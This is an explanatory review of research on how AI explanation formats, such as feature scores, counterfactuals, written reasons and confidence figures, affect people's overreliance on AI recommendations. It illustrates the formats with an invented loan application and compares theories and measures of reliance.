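# How the format of an AI explanation affects overreliance and cognitive effort

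## What overreliance, explanation format and cognitive effort mean

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong. It can occur when an AI system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist may review a scan on which software has marked a suspected tumour, or a loan officer may open a file that already shows a suggested refusal. The explanation may list the inputs that counted most, describe an earlier customer or give reasons in a paragraph. Explanation format means both the kind of content an explanation gives and how the screen shows it. Researchers compare formats hoping to find one that helps people tell right recommendations from wrong ones without requiring too much cognitive effort, the mental work a person puts into a decision.

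### Four outcomes

Since the person can accept or reject and the AI can be right or wrong, a decision has four possible outcomes.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **Person rejects** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Researchers usually report overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and underreliance as the share of its correct answers that people reject. Overall accuracy can hide both. For example, a loan officer who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right 90% of the time will decide 90% of cases correctly but have an overreliance rate of 100%.

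People can also agree with a wrong recommendation without relying on it, because they would have made the same mistake alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting acceptances does not separate this kind of agreement from reliance. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues therefore proposed that people decide first, see the advice and then decide again, and that experimenters count only the cases in which the first decision and the advice differ. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also defines reliance only for cases of disagreement. On this narrower view, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) shares, overreliance means changing a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

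The choice of definition can greatly change a result. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases, and an officer would have made the same mistake unaided in 40 of them. He keeps to the mistake in those 40 and drops his own right answer in 15 of the other 60. Overreliance is then 55% by the broad definition (55 of 100) and 25% by the narrow one (15 of 60). The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) gave up a right answer for wrong AI advice on only 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly, but those include questions where the AI was right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers and found that ten used the broad definition, ten used the narrow one and two used a third scheme.

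### One loan application in seven formats

An invented loan application shows how the formats differ. An applicant asks a bank for £12,000 over four years. She earns £30,000 a year, owes £9,000 elsewhere, has held her job for 14 months and missed one card payment last year. The bank's AI estimates her chance of repaying in full at 64% and recommends refusal for anyone below 75%. The loan officer might see only the word "Refuse", a bare recommendation of the kind experiments usually use as the comparison condition. His screen could also show any of the following.

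| Format | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Feature explanation | Average applicant: 85%. Existing debts −14, missed payment −9, time in job −3, income +5. |
| Similar past case | A past customer earned £31,000, owed £8,500, had missed one payment and borrowed £11,000. He stopped paying in the second year. |
| Rule | The system refuses applicants who owe more than 25% of their income and missed a payment in the past year. |
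| Counterfactual explanation | Had she owed £7,500, with everything else the same, the system would have recommended approval. |
| Written reasons | She already owes close to a third of her income and recently missed a payment, so a further £12,000 would strain her budget. |
| Confidence figure | Chance of full repayment 64%, chance of default 36%. |
| Arguments for and against | For approval: a steady income, and every other bill paid on time. Against: existing debts, a missed payment, a short time in the job. |

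With the feature explanation, the officer can look for an input that should not matter, such as a postcode, and check the debts against the file, but he cannot tell whether 14 points is the right weight for the debts. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) showed 19 people in a laboratory fictional automated decisions, including loan refusals. One participant made the same complaint, accepting that existing debts were relevant but finding their score of minus 7 "kinda out of proportion".

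An officer might also wrongly infer from the numbers that clearing the debts would add 14 points. The numbers follow the pattern of SHAP, a widely used method that splits a prediction into one contribution per input, so that the average prediction plus the contributions equals the result (85 − 14 − 9 − 3 + 5 = 64). *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of inference holds only if the model is additive, meaning that the effect of each input does not depend on the others. In one of the paper's heart-disease examples, the SHAP values for age rose with age across similar patients, yet raising only the age of the patient in question lowered the predicted risk.

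A similar past case is easier to grasp because the officer can compare the applicant with one past borrower. But he does not learn from it how many other people like her repaid, or why that borrower stopped repaying. Participants in the study by Binns and colleagues raised both objections, and one said that a past borrower might have fallen terminally ill.

The rule takes a minute to apply, because it only requires working out that £9,000 is 30% of £30,000 and checking the file for the missed payment. It doesn't show how often people who meet both conditions repay anyway, or what the system does with people who meet only one.

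Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), more for the refused applicant than for the officer. They wanted her to understand the decision, have grounds for contesting it and know what to change. The ideal counterfactual changes the inputs as little as possible and holds everything else constant. For the officer, its main use is to show how close the case is to approval, here £1,500 of debt away. When an application is approved, it can also show how comfortably the applicant passed, a use that *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) describes.

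Several counterfactuals can be true at once. An income of £36,000 might also have reversed the refusal, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that a varied set will often be more informative than the single nearest one. Readers also tend to add their own assumptions. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who needs another $10,000 in her account and plans to save it over two years. She assumes that a larger balance would also be enough and that the offer will still stand when she is 34, but neither follows from the counterfactual. The counterfactual also doesn't show that a person who owes £7,500 is a safer borrower, because it describes the model, which may be inaccurate.

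A contrastive explanation is similar, but explains why the AI gave one answer rather than a particular alternative, for instance why it recommended refusing the loan rather than offering a smaller one of £6,000.

Written reasons are the most natural to read, and *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) notes that language models now produce them fluently for people without technical training. The officer can check each stated fact, but he cannot see whether those facts contributed to the 64%. Raees and Papangelis point to work on explanations that are wrong when the recommendation is right, and the reverse, so the refusal may still be wrong even if everything in the paragraph is correct.

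The confidence figure gives no reason for the prediction, but it helps the loan officer decide where to spend his time, since a case at 64% deserves a second look more than one at 20%. Only the bank's records could show whether about 64 in every 100 applicants with a 64% score repay.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, favours explanations that give arguments for and against, preferably without a recommendation. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that sets out the evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the user is considering. The officer can test each argument and look for missing ones, but he has to weigh them himself. If the system makes no recommendation, he has nothing to accept or reject, so the four outcomes no longer apply in their simple form.

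An interface can change the order of steps as well as the content. It might show the officer a question before the answer, or require him to record his own decision first. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for rules that make people think before accepting a recommendation.

The officer needs to know whether this woman will repay. The feature explanation, the rule, the counterfactual and the confidence figure mostly describe how the system behaves, and he has to work out what that implies about her. The verification cost of a recommendation is the time and effort he needs to find out whether it is right. An explanation can be accurate and clear without reducing that time and effort.

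### Trust, reliance and effort

Reliance is behaviour that researchers can observe, while trust is an attitude they mostly learn about by asking people. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general and turn down one piece of advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice.

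Questionnaire answers predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the AI followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. A format that raises trust scores may therefore do little to improve appropriate reliance and could make overreliance worse.

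Effort should similarly be separated into the work a task demands, the work a person puts in and the work that person reports feeling. Reading arguments for and against demands more of the officer than reading the word "Refuse", as *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges in recommending the format for high-stakes decisions. On a busy afternoon he may skip the arguments, so the added demand doesn't increase the work he puts in. In five of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, experimenters asked about "mental demand", which measures how much work people felt the task required. Such feelings can be misleading. Miller cites experiments in which people thought they had understood an explanation that contained no useful information.

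### Automation bias and the hope placed in explanations

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore contradictory information from elsewhere, even when that information is correct. Early research on it predates today's AI and dealt largely with cockpits. In one study, every pilot who received a false alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced the power. Psychologists call acting on a false alert a commission error, and missing a problem because the system failed to flag it an omission error.

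The opposite of overreliance is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from a machine that they would have accepted from a person. Miller describes both problems among users of early decision-support tools. The people who built the tools had assumed that users would consider each recommendation and follow it when it was sound, but many users ignored the tools and others followed them blindly.

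Explanations seemed likely to solve both problems. A user who can see the reasons for a recommendation can criticise them when they are bad, and has cause to drop unwarranted distrust when they are good. By 2023, according to Schemmer and colleagues, most researchers who had studied appropriate reliance had proposed explanations as the way to achieve it. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for professional users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to Günther and colleagues, this duty applies to stand-alone systems from December 2027. Both approaches depend on the assumption that people will read an explanation and test it, which Miller judged unfounded in 2023.

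### Deference in 2026

Recent experiments suggest that plain AI answers still influence people strongly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each participant saw six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could choose whether to consult it. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically. The table shows the share of questions that participants declined to answer when nothing was at stake.

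| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | 853 | 35% | 1% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When there were no stakes, their accuracy, pooled across experiments, was 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for people without AI, so some participants must have given up answers they would have got right without it. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, the average rating was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

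Participants may have guessed freely because a wrong answer cost them nothing, so in experiments 2 to 4 Marcoccia and colleagues also tested groups who gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. These stakes helped slightly. In the third experiment, they raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16%. Under the same stakes, people with AI withheld 8% of answers, compared with 41% for people without it. The improvement fits older findings on automation bias, in which people held accountable for accuracy made fewer commission errors.

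The size of the effect is harder to generalise. Newer models often answered most of the same questions correctly, and nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers disappear to the same degree when the AI is usually right. People used to good answers from AI also had some reason to feel confident, since nothing on the screen warned them that this system was nearly always wrong. Withholding an answer is a third option, outside the four outcomes, like a loan officer passing a file to a senior colleague. Wharton researchers measured overreliance, which they call "cognitive surrender", more directly. People in their experiments accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

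Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare explanation formats. Their participants saw an answer of a few sentences at most. Other experiments are needed to test whether a confidence figure or a list of arguments on both sides would have led more participants to stay with "I don't know".

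## Theories of when people check a recommendation

Whether a confidence figure or a list of arguments makes people more careful depends on why they accept recommendations. Researchers have proposed four main accounts: people may use rules of thumb about the AI, find fluent reasons convincing, be unable to confirm the answer, or judge that checking isn't worth the effort. All four could apply to the same person at different times, but they lead to different expectations about explanation formats.

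### Rules of thumb

Dual-process theory divides thinking into a fast, intuitive kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). Deliberate thinking is tiring, so people save it for a minority of decisions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) used the theory to explain why explanations had done so little to reduce overreliance. The paper proposed that people judge the AI's competence overall, take the presence of an explanation as one more sign of competence, and rarely test individual explanations. For example, a loan officer who has seen the system do well for a month stops reading the breakdown of points, but feels safer because it is there.

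If this is right, it should matter little whether people see a feature explanation or a counterfactual, and any explanation could make them more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. Cognitive forcing, which Buçinca and colleagues later tested, would be a better remedy.

An experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) gives the account some support. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from an AI that was better at the task than they were. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed the data in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Highlighting the words that counted most for the AI raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points compared with showing only the recommendation, but highlighting random words, which carries no information about the review, still raised it by about 7. Participants also accepted the AI's answers more often, so the most likely reason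 for the gain is that any highlighting made them more willing to follow an AI that was usually right.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users looked at the explanations, but that the explanations did not change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they were. It concludes that the explanations served as a "reassurance cue". This conclusion goes beyond the data, because reassurance should have raised acceptance or confidence. Users may just as well have read the explanations and found nothing relevant to the decision.

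*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) extends dual-process theory with a System 3, which is thinking done outside the brain by an AI. Its three experiments had 1,372 participants and used an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that tempt people into a wrong intuitive answer. "Cognitive surrender" was greater among participants with more trust in AI and a lower need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

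### Persuasion

According to the persuasion account, people do read the explanation, and its reasons make the answer seem more likely to be correct, even when it is wrong. Language models add to this concern because they can write a plausible case for almost any answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions and found that reasons written by language models changed how plausible people found an answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations raised people's confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

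Written reasons should then cause more overreliance than a confidence figure or a row of numbers. Giving arguments on both sides should cause less overreliance, because the arguments support opposite conclusions.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, directly varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were. Each of 320 online participants made 20 judgements, either about whether a student would pass a course or about whether a person earned more than a certain amount. They saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than those who saw only the prediction, but were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose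 at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones, which may explain why accuracy did not improve.

The results for the extreme style do not fit a simple version of the account, which predicts that this style would produce the most reliance. Reliance instead appeared to taper off, and people took longer to decide. Showing reasons seems to have mattered more than how forcefully the AI stated them, as the rules-of-thumb account would also predict.

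### Verifiability

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person confirm the answer. In its main example, finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Even a route that is 90% complete should help, because it removes most of the work. A route helps less when the question is which of three exits is nearest. If the AI draws only the route to the exit it names, the person still has to find and measure the other two routes.

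The same format can therefore work for one task and fail for another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born. Highlights in a film review show which words the AI weighed, but a review can praise the special effects and still be negative overall. Fok and Weld describe two ways in which such explanations mislead. The AI can give a credible reason for a wrong answer, so the person doesn't notice the error. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which leads the person to reject the answer. Even someone who avoids rejecting a correct answer has to solve the problem from scratch.

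To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation let people confirm the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, the recommendation and a confidence score produced the gain without any explanation. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed confirmation after the results were known. All five successes came from mazes or question answering, and none of the 29 comparisons involved counterfactuals.

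Later results on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, fit this account better than the persuasion account. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who read a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the recommendation. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5%. If the explanations had only persuaded people, readers would have corrected fewer wrong answers. Readers can check the steps of a logical argument against the question, although these readers still missed more than half of the errors.

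The loan officer has a harder time checking a recommendation because repayment is in the future and depends partly on luck. None of the seven formats can confirm that the applicant will repay. At best, an explanation can reveal a gross error, such as citing a missed payment that does not appear in the applicant's file.

### Costs and benefits

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) observe that people sometimes check AI recommendations. For example, few would send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss without reading it. In their account, people choose whether to accept a recommendation, verify it or do the task alone by weighing the effort of each strategy against its likely benefit, often without being aware of it.

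This may explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Reading an AI's written argument for its answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so the explanation saved participants little effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance more when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow, and that overreliance would fall as the reward for a right answer rose. They tested these predictions with mazes.

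The trade-off is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a right answer is worth 10 to the loan officer and a wrong one nothing. The AI is right 80% of the time, and if he checks, his final answer is right 95% of the time. Accepting is then worth 8 on average, and checking is worth 9.5 minus the cost of the effort. Checking pays only if it costs less than 1.5. In general:

*highest cost worth paying = value of a right answer × (accuracy with a check − accuracy of the AI)*

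If a right answer were worth 20, he could spend up to 3 on a check. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 38.9% of people said high-stakes subjects prompt them to double-check AI answers. This fits the formula, but the behavior is self-reported.

The format of an explanation changes how much effort it takes to check a recommendation. Suppose that checking a bare recommendation takes the officer 3 units of effort, and that the benefit of checking is worth between 1 and 2 units to him. If a format lowers the effort to 2, he should still accept the recommendation without checking. If it lowers the effort to 1, he should check. An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still have no visible effect in an experiment.

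People are unlikely to switch so sharply. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), simulated people solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or check it. The chance of each choice is proportional to e^(θU), where U is the choice's value and a higher θ makes people more likely to pick the most valuable choice. If θ is 1 and the officer considers only accepting and checking, he checks 18% of cases when the burden of checking subtracts 3 from its value, 38% when it subtracts 2 and 62% when it subtracts 1.

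If the AI is instead right 97% of the time, accepting is worth 9.7. The same check is then never worthwhile, even if it takes no effort, because the officer makes mistakes too. Suppose he checks by working out his own yes-or-no answer, which is right 95% of the time, and his errors are unrelated to the AI's. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 63% of the time, so he would do better to drop his own answer. The AI that is right 80% of the time is right in only about 17% of disagreements.

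All of this depends on the officer knowing how accurate the AI is. In the simulation, people learn its true accuracy only when they verify its recommendations, and using it without verifying leaves them with a more favorable impression. An officer who believes the AI is right 97% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time, has no reason to check it and so may never discover his mistake.

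### When accepting a wrong answer is the best choice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* objects mainly that the usual definition of overreliance judges people by how a case turned out, when it should compare them with a rational person who had the same information. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and checking a recommendation takes more effort than the expected benefit of catching an error justifies. The best policy is then to accept every recommendation. Someone who does so will accept all the wrong ones, so their overreliance rate will be 100%, even though every choice was reasonable given the information they had.

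Fok and Weld raise the same objection with two loan applicants whose files are identical. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who accepts both predictions relies on the AI appropriately in one case and overrelies on it in the other, although he could not have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would count reliance as appropriate whenever the AI is more likely to be right than the person. Someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare cases when it is wrong.

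The objection is right about blame, but it doesn't show that overreliance is harmless. The officer makes the effort of checking, but the applicant and the bank bear most of the harm from a wrong decision, so the policy that is best for him can serve them poorly.

People also fail to use information they have. *A Decision Theoretic Framework* separates this failure from following the AI too often. In an invented example, the officer and the AI disagree in 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them.

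| Policy | Times he follows the AI | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Make the best use of the files | 70 | 5 | 90 |
| Follow the AI 75 times, choosing the cases as well as possible | 75 | 9 | 87 |
| What the officer does | 75 | 15 | 75 |

The officer follows the AI in five more cases than he should, which lowers his right decisions from 90 to 87. He loses another 12 by following it in the wrong cases. Even if he used the files as well as possible, he would still accept five wrong answers, because nothing in the files for those cases showed the error.

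The paper found a similar pattern when it reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) on LSAT questions. Participants followed the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, which warnings that make people more sceptical of every recommendation would not fix. The calculation compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who knows how often the AI is right on each kind of question, so the gap between them probably overstates the improvement that better explanations could bring.

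Guo and colleagues take the argument further by proving that explanations add nothing for a perfectly rational user. A program calculates an explanation from the inputs and the AI's output, so someone who already has both, and knows how they relate to the right answer, gains no new information from it. The written reasons in the loan example include the fact that the applicant owes close to a third of her income, but the officer could have worked that out from the £9,000 and the £30,000 in her file. Offering him the explanation assumes that he would not have done so. The proof doesn't cover systems that use inputs the officer cannot see.

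For the same reason, Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can help without letting people confirm the answer, by prompting them to use what they already know. For example, a note that the system does badly with people who have recently changed jobs would not confirm anything about this applicant, but it might lead the officer to consider what he knows about her employer.

### The case for and against counterfactuals

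A counterfactual might prompt that kind of thinking because it brings two possibilities to mind. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people heard that if there had been roses in a shop, there would have been lilies. They looked at a picture of roses and lilies and then, within a few hundred milliseconds, at a picture of the same flowers crossed out. People who heard "if there are roses then there are lilies" tended to look only at the first picture. Listeners seem to picture both the imagined situation and the real one without being told to.

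For the loan officer, the two possibilities are that an applicant owes £9,000 and is refused, or owes £7,500 and is approved. Comparing them can lead him to ask whether £1,500 of debt really separates a bad risk from a good one. A feature explanation showing that existing debts took 14 points off the score prompts that question less directly.

One argument against counterfactual explanations is that they require the reader to compare what happened with what would have happened if the inputs had been different. This takes working memory to hold both possibilities, the ability to set one aside while thinking about the other, and attention to switch between them. Byrne lists these demands in explaining why children take years to master counterfactual thinking. Adults make such comparisons quickly in simple examples about flowers, but an officer with 40 files and several changed inputs in each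 may not. The extra work is wasted if he never questions the recommendation. Even if he does, the counterfactual doesn't help him answer his question, because it describes the system rather than the applicant. Byrne also reports that people rate counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predict an AI's decisions no better with them.

Counterfactual explanations may also persuade people. Byrne and colleagues asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One was certain to save 200, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When those who had made the usual choice were told that an AI proposed the opposite, about a fifth to a quarter switched. Between a third and nearly half switched when the AI added that the outcome in earlier cases would have been worse under the other programme, while a matching causal explanation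 seemed to have no such effect. Byrne suggests that the counterfactual helped people think through the alternatives. But both programmes save 200 people on average, so neither choice is an error, and we can't tell from the result whether people reasoned better or simply deferred to the AI.

Evidence from Guo and colleagues seems more favourable. In their analysis of chest X-rays, counterfactual examples carried more information about the right decision than two common kinds of feature explanation, LIME and SHAP. But each example was a real past case, the most similar one that the AI had answered differently. The examples are therefore closer to the similar past case in the loan table than to a statement about what would have happened if the applicant had owed less.

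### Observations that would separate the accounts

Acceptance rates alone cannot show which account is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, different ways of presenting its advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they told right advice from wrong. People could have been using a rule of thumb or been persuaded, or perhaps no version made checking easy enough. Measuring need for cognition doesn't help much either, because people who dislike effortful thinking may rely on rules of thumb or may find each check more effortful.

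Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative, because the accounts then lead to different predictions.

| Change | Rules of thumb | Persuasion | Verifiability | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random content replaces the real explanation | Acceptance stays about the same | Acceptance falls if the reasons stop making sense | People catch fewer errors | People check less, or solve the task alone |
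| A right answer earns more | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors only if people can confirm the answer | More checking |
| The same facts appear in more convincing prose | Little change | More acceptance of right and wrong answers | No change | No change unless the text is easier to check |

Results on rewards are mixed. Vasconcelos and colleagues found less overreliance in their maze tasks when correct answers paid more. Shaw and Nave found that payment and feedback improved performance overall, but that a faulty AI still lowered accuracy. This result is compatible with the cost-benefit account if the payment was too small to justify the effort of checking, so an experiment would need several levels of reward to test the account.

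Records of what people do before they decide are even better evidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) counted link clicks and web searches. When the interface showed the AI's uncertainty about each relationship stated in its answer, people made an average of 0.34 searches when the AI was wrong and 0.16 when it was right. Without uncertainty information, people's checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. The cost-benefit account predicts this extra searching in riskier cases, but people could also have been following a rule of thumb to search whenever the interface shows uncertainty. Making the display misleading for some answers would help to distinguish these explanations. People who weigh costs and benefits should come to ignore the display once their own searches show that it is unreliable, whereas people following a fixed rule should keep searching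 wherever it shows uncertainty.

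## How reliance, effort and attention are measured

To test whether an explanation makes loan officers more careful, an experimenter can count the wrong AI recommendations they accept. This count doesn't show how many right recommendations they rejected, or whether they thought harder or just became more suspicious. Measures of reliance, effort and attention each provide part of the answer, and their results often conflict.

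### Why one reliance rate misleads

Suppose an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Officers see the recommendations either alone or with explanations in a new format that makes them more sceptical.

| | Bare recommendation | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Overreliance rate | 60% | 30% |
| Right recommendations rejected | 4 of 80 | 12 of 80 |
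| Underreliance rate | 5% | 15% |
| Right decisions | 84 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The format halved overreliance, but accuracy fell because the officers caught six more wrong recommendations and rejected eight more correct ones. Reporting only overreliance would hide that fall. The format would still be worth using if accepting a wrong recommendation did at least a third more harm than rejecting a correct one.

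The result also depends on how often the AI is right:

*accuracy = share of recommendations that are right × (1 − underreliance rate) + share that are wrong × (1 − overreliance rate)*

If the AI were right only half the time and the rates stayed the same, the new format would raise accuracy from 67.5% to 77.5%. Accuracy is the same with both formats when the AI is right 75% of the time. Experimenters often show people more errors than they would meet in practice. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, used a system that was right 86% of the time, but chose the cases so that it was wrong on half of them. A format that makes people more sceptical can therefore raise accuracy in an experiment but lower it in practice.

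Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance, so at least five gave a rate for overreliance but not for underreliance. A single score that combines right and wrong recommendations can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They seem to have followed the AI slightly more often overall, which raises the combined score when the AI is usually right, as it was here.

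### Switching after advice

Some measures compare people's final decisions with the AI's advice, regardless of who was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction is the share of decisions that people change after seeing its advice. Each was used in eight of the 22 papers. In the example above, the agreement fraction falls from 88% to 74%, but this doesn't show whether the officers' decisions improved.

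For numerical judgements, researchers can calculate how far a person moved towards the advice:

*influence of the advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

An officer who first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 80%, sees the AI's estimate of 64% and settles on 72% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which gives a score of 0.5. Whether a score is good or bad depends on whether the AI was right. The score is undefined when the first estimate matches the advice.

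The two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed take correctness into account. Both require people to answer before they see the advice.

*relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept against the AI's wrong answer ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong*

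A perfect score on both measures is 100%. The officer who dropped 15 of his 60 right answers for wrong advice would have a relative self-reliance of 75%, and the remaining 25% is his overreliance in the narrow sense. Cabitza and colleagues use a third scheme, which classes changing a wrong answer to the AI's right one as "beneficial over-reliance", although most researchers would call it appropriate.

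Schemmer and colleagues tested the ratios in 2023 with 200 online participants, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's judgment raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, not a significant change. They concluded that participants had not simply followed the AI more often, since that would have lowered relative self-reliance significantly.

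The evidence for this is weak. The increase only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and a small fall in relative self-reliance could have gone undetected. Each participant saw eight wrong recommendations and got about 55% of their first answers right, so a typical person contributed only about four cases to each ratio. Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without them, while guessing would have given 50%.

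The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with feature explanations (99% confidence interval), but lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval). Reporting only the first result would make the examples look like a success. Both intervals are wide, so either effect could be trivial or large.

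Asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice may itself change how they behave, because it is a form of cognitive forcing. Twenty of the 22 papers in the review used this procedure, so their participants may have relied on the AI less than people who see its advice immediately. In the experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people first recorded a more or less instinctive choice, then paid more attention to explanations that surprised them. The paper predicts the same pattern when people don't record a first choice, but the experiment did not test this.

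In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, Fogliato and colleagues compared people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's with people who saw the AI's at once. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. However, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* reanalyzed the experiment and showed that the best achievable scores differed between the groups, which makes their similar accuracy harder to interpret.

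If an explanation exposes a mistake that the person and the AI share, the decision improves but neither ratio changes.

### Following too often or in the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework* starts from a simpler quantity, the reliance level, which is the probability that a person's final decision matches the AI's recommendation when their own answer was different. A person overrelies if their reliance level is higher than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information. The paper then measures the loss from each kind of mistake.

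For the officer who disagreed with the AI in 100 cases, the baseline is the 70 decisions he would get right by either always or never following it, whichever is better. The benchmark is the 90 he would get right by making the best use of the files, so he could gain at most 20 over the baseline. He got 75 right. If he had followed the AI just as often, but in the cases where that was the best choice, he would have got 87 right.

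*reliance loss = (90 − 87) ÷ 20 = 15%*

*discrimination loss = (87 − 75) ÷ 20 = 60%*

The officer achieves the remaining 25% of the possible gain. Measuring losses in right decisions or in money has an advantage over measuring how far his reliance level is from the ideal one, because a departure from the ideal level doesn't always make the results worse. If he and the AI were both guessing, for example, every reliance level would give equally poor results.

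Dividing the loss this way can reveal differences between formats that seem equally good. In the paper's reanalysis of Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, colouring words by importance and stating the AI's accuracy led to similar reliance losses, but stating the accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss. According to the reanalysis, the experiment also had a weakness, because the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of both sets of answers would barely have beaten the AI alone.

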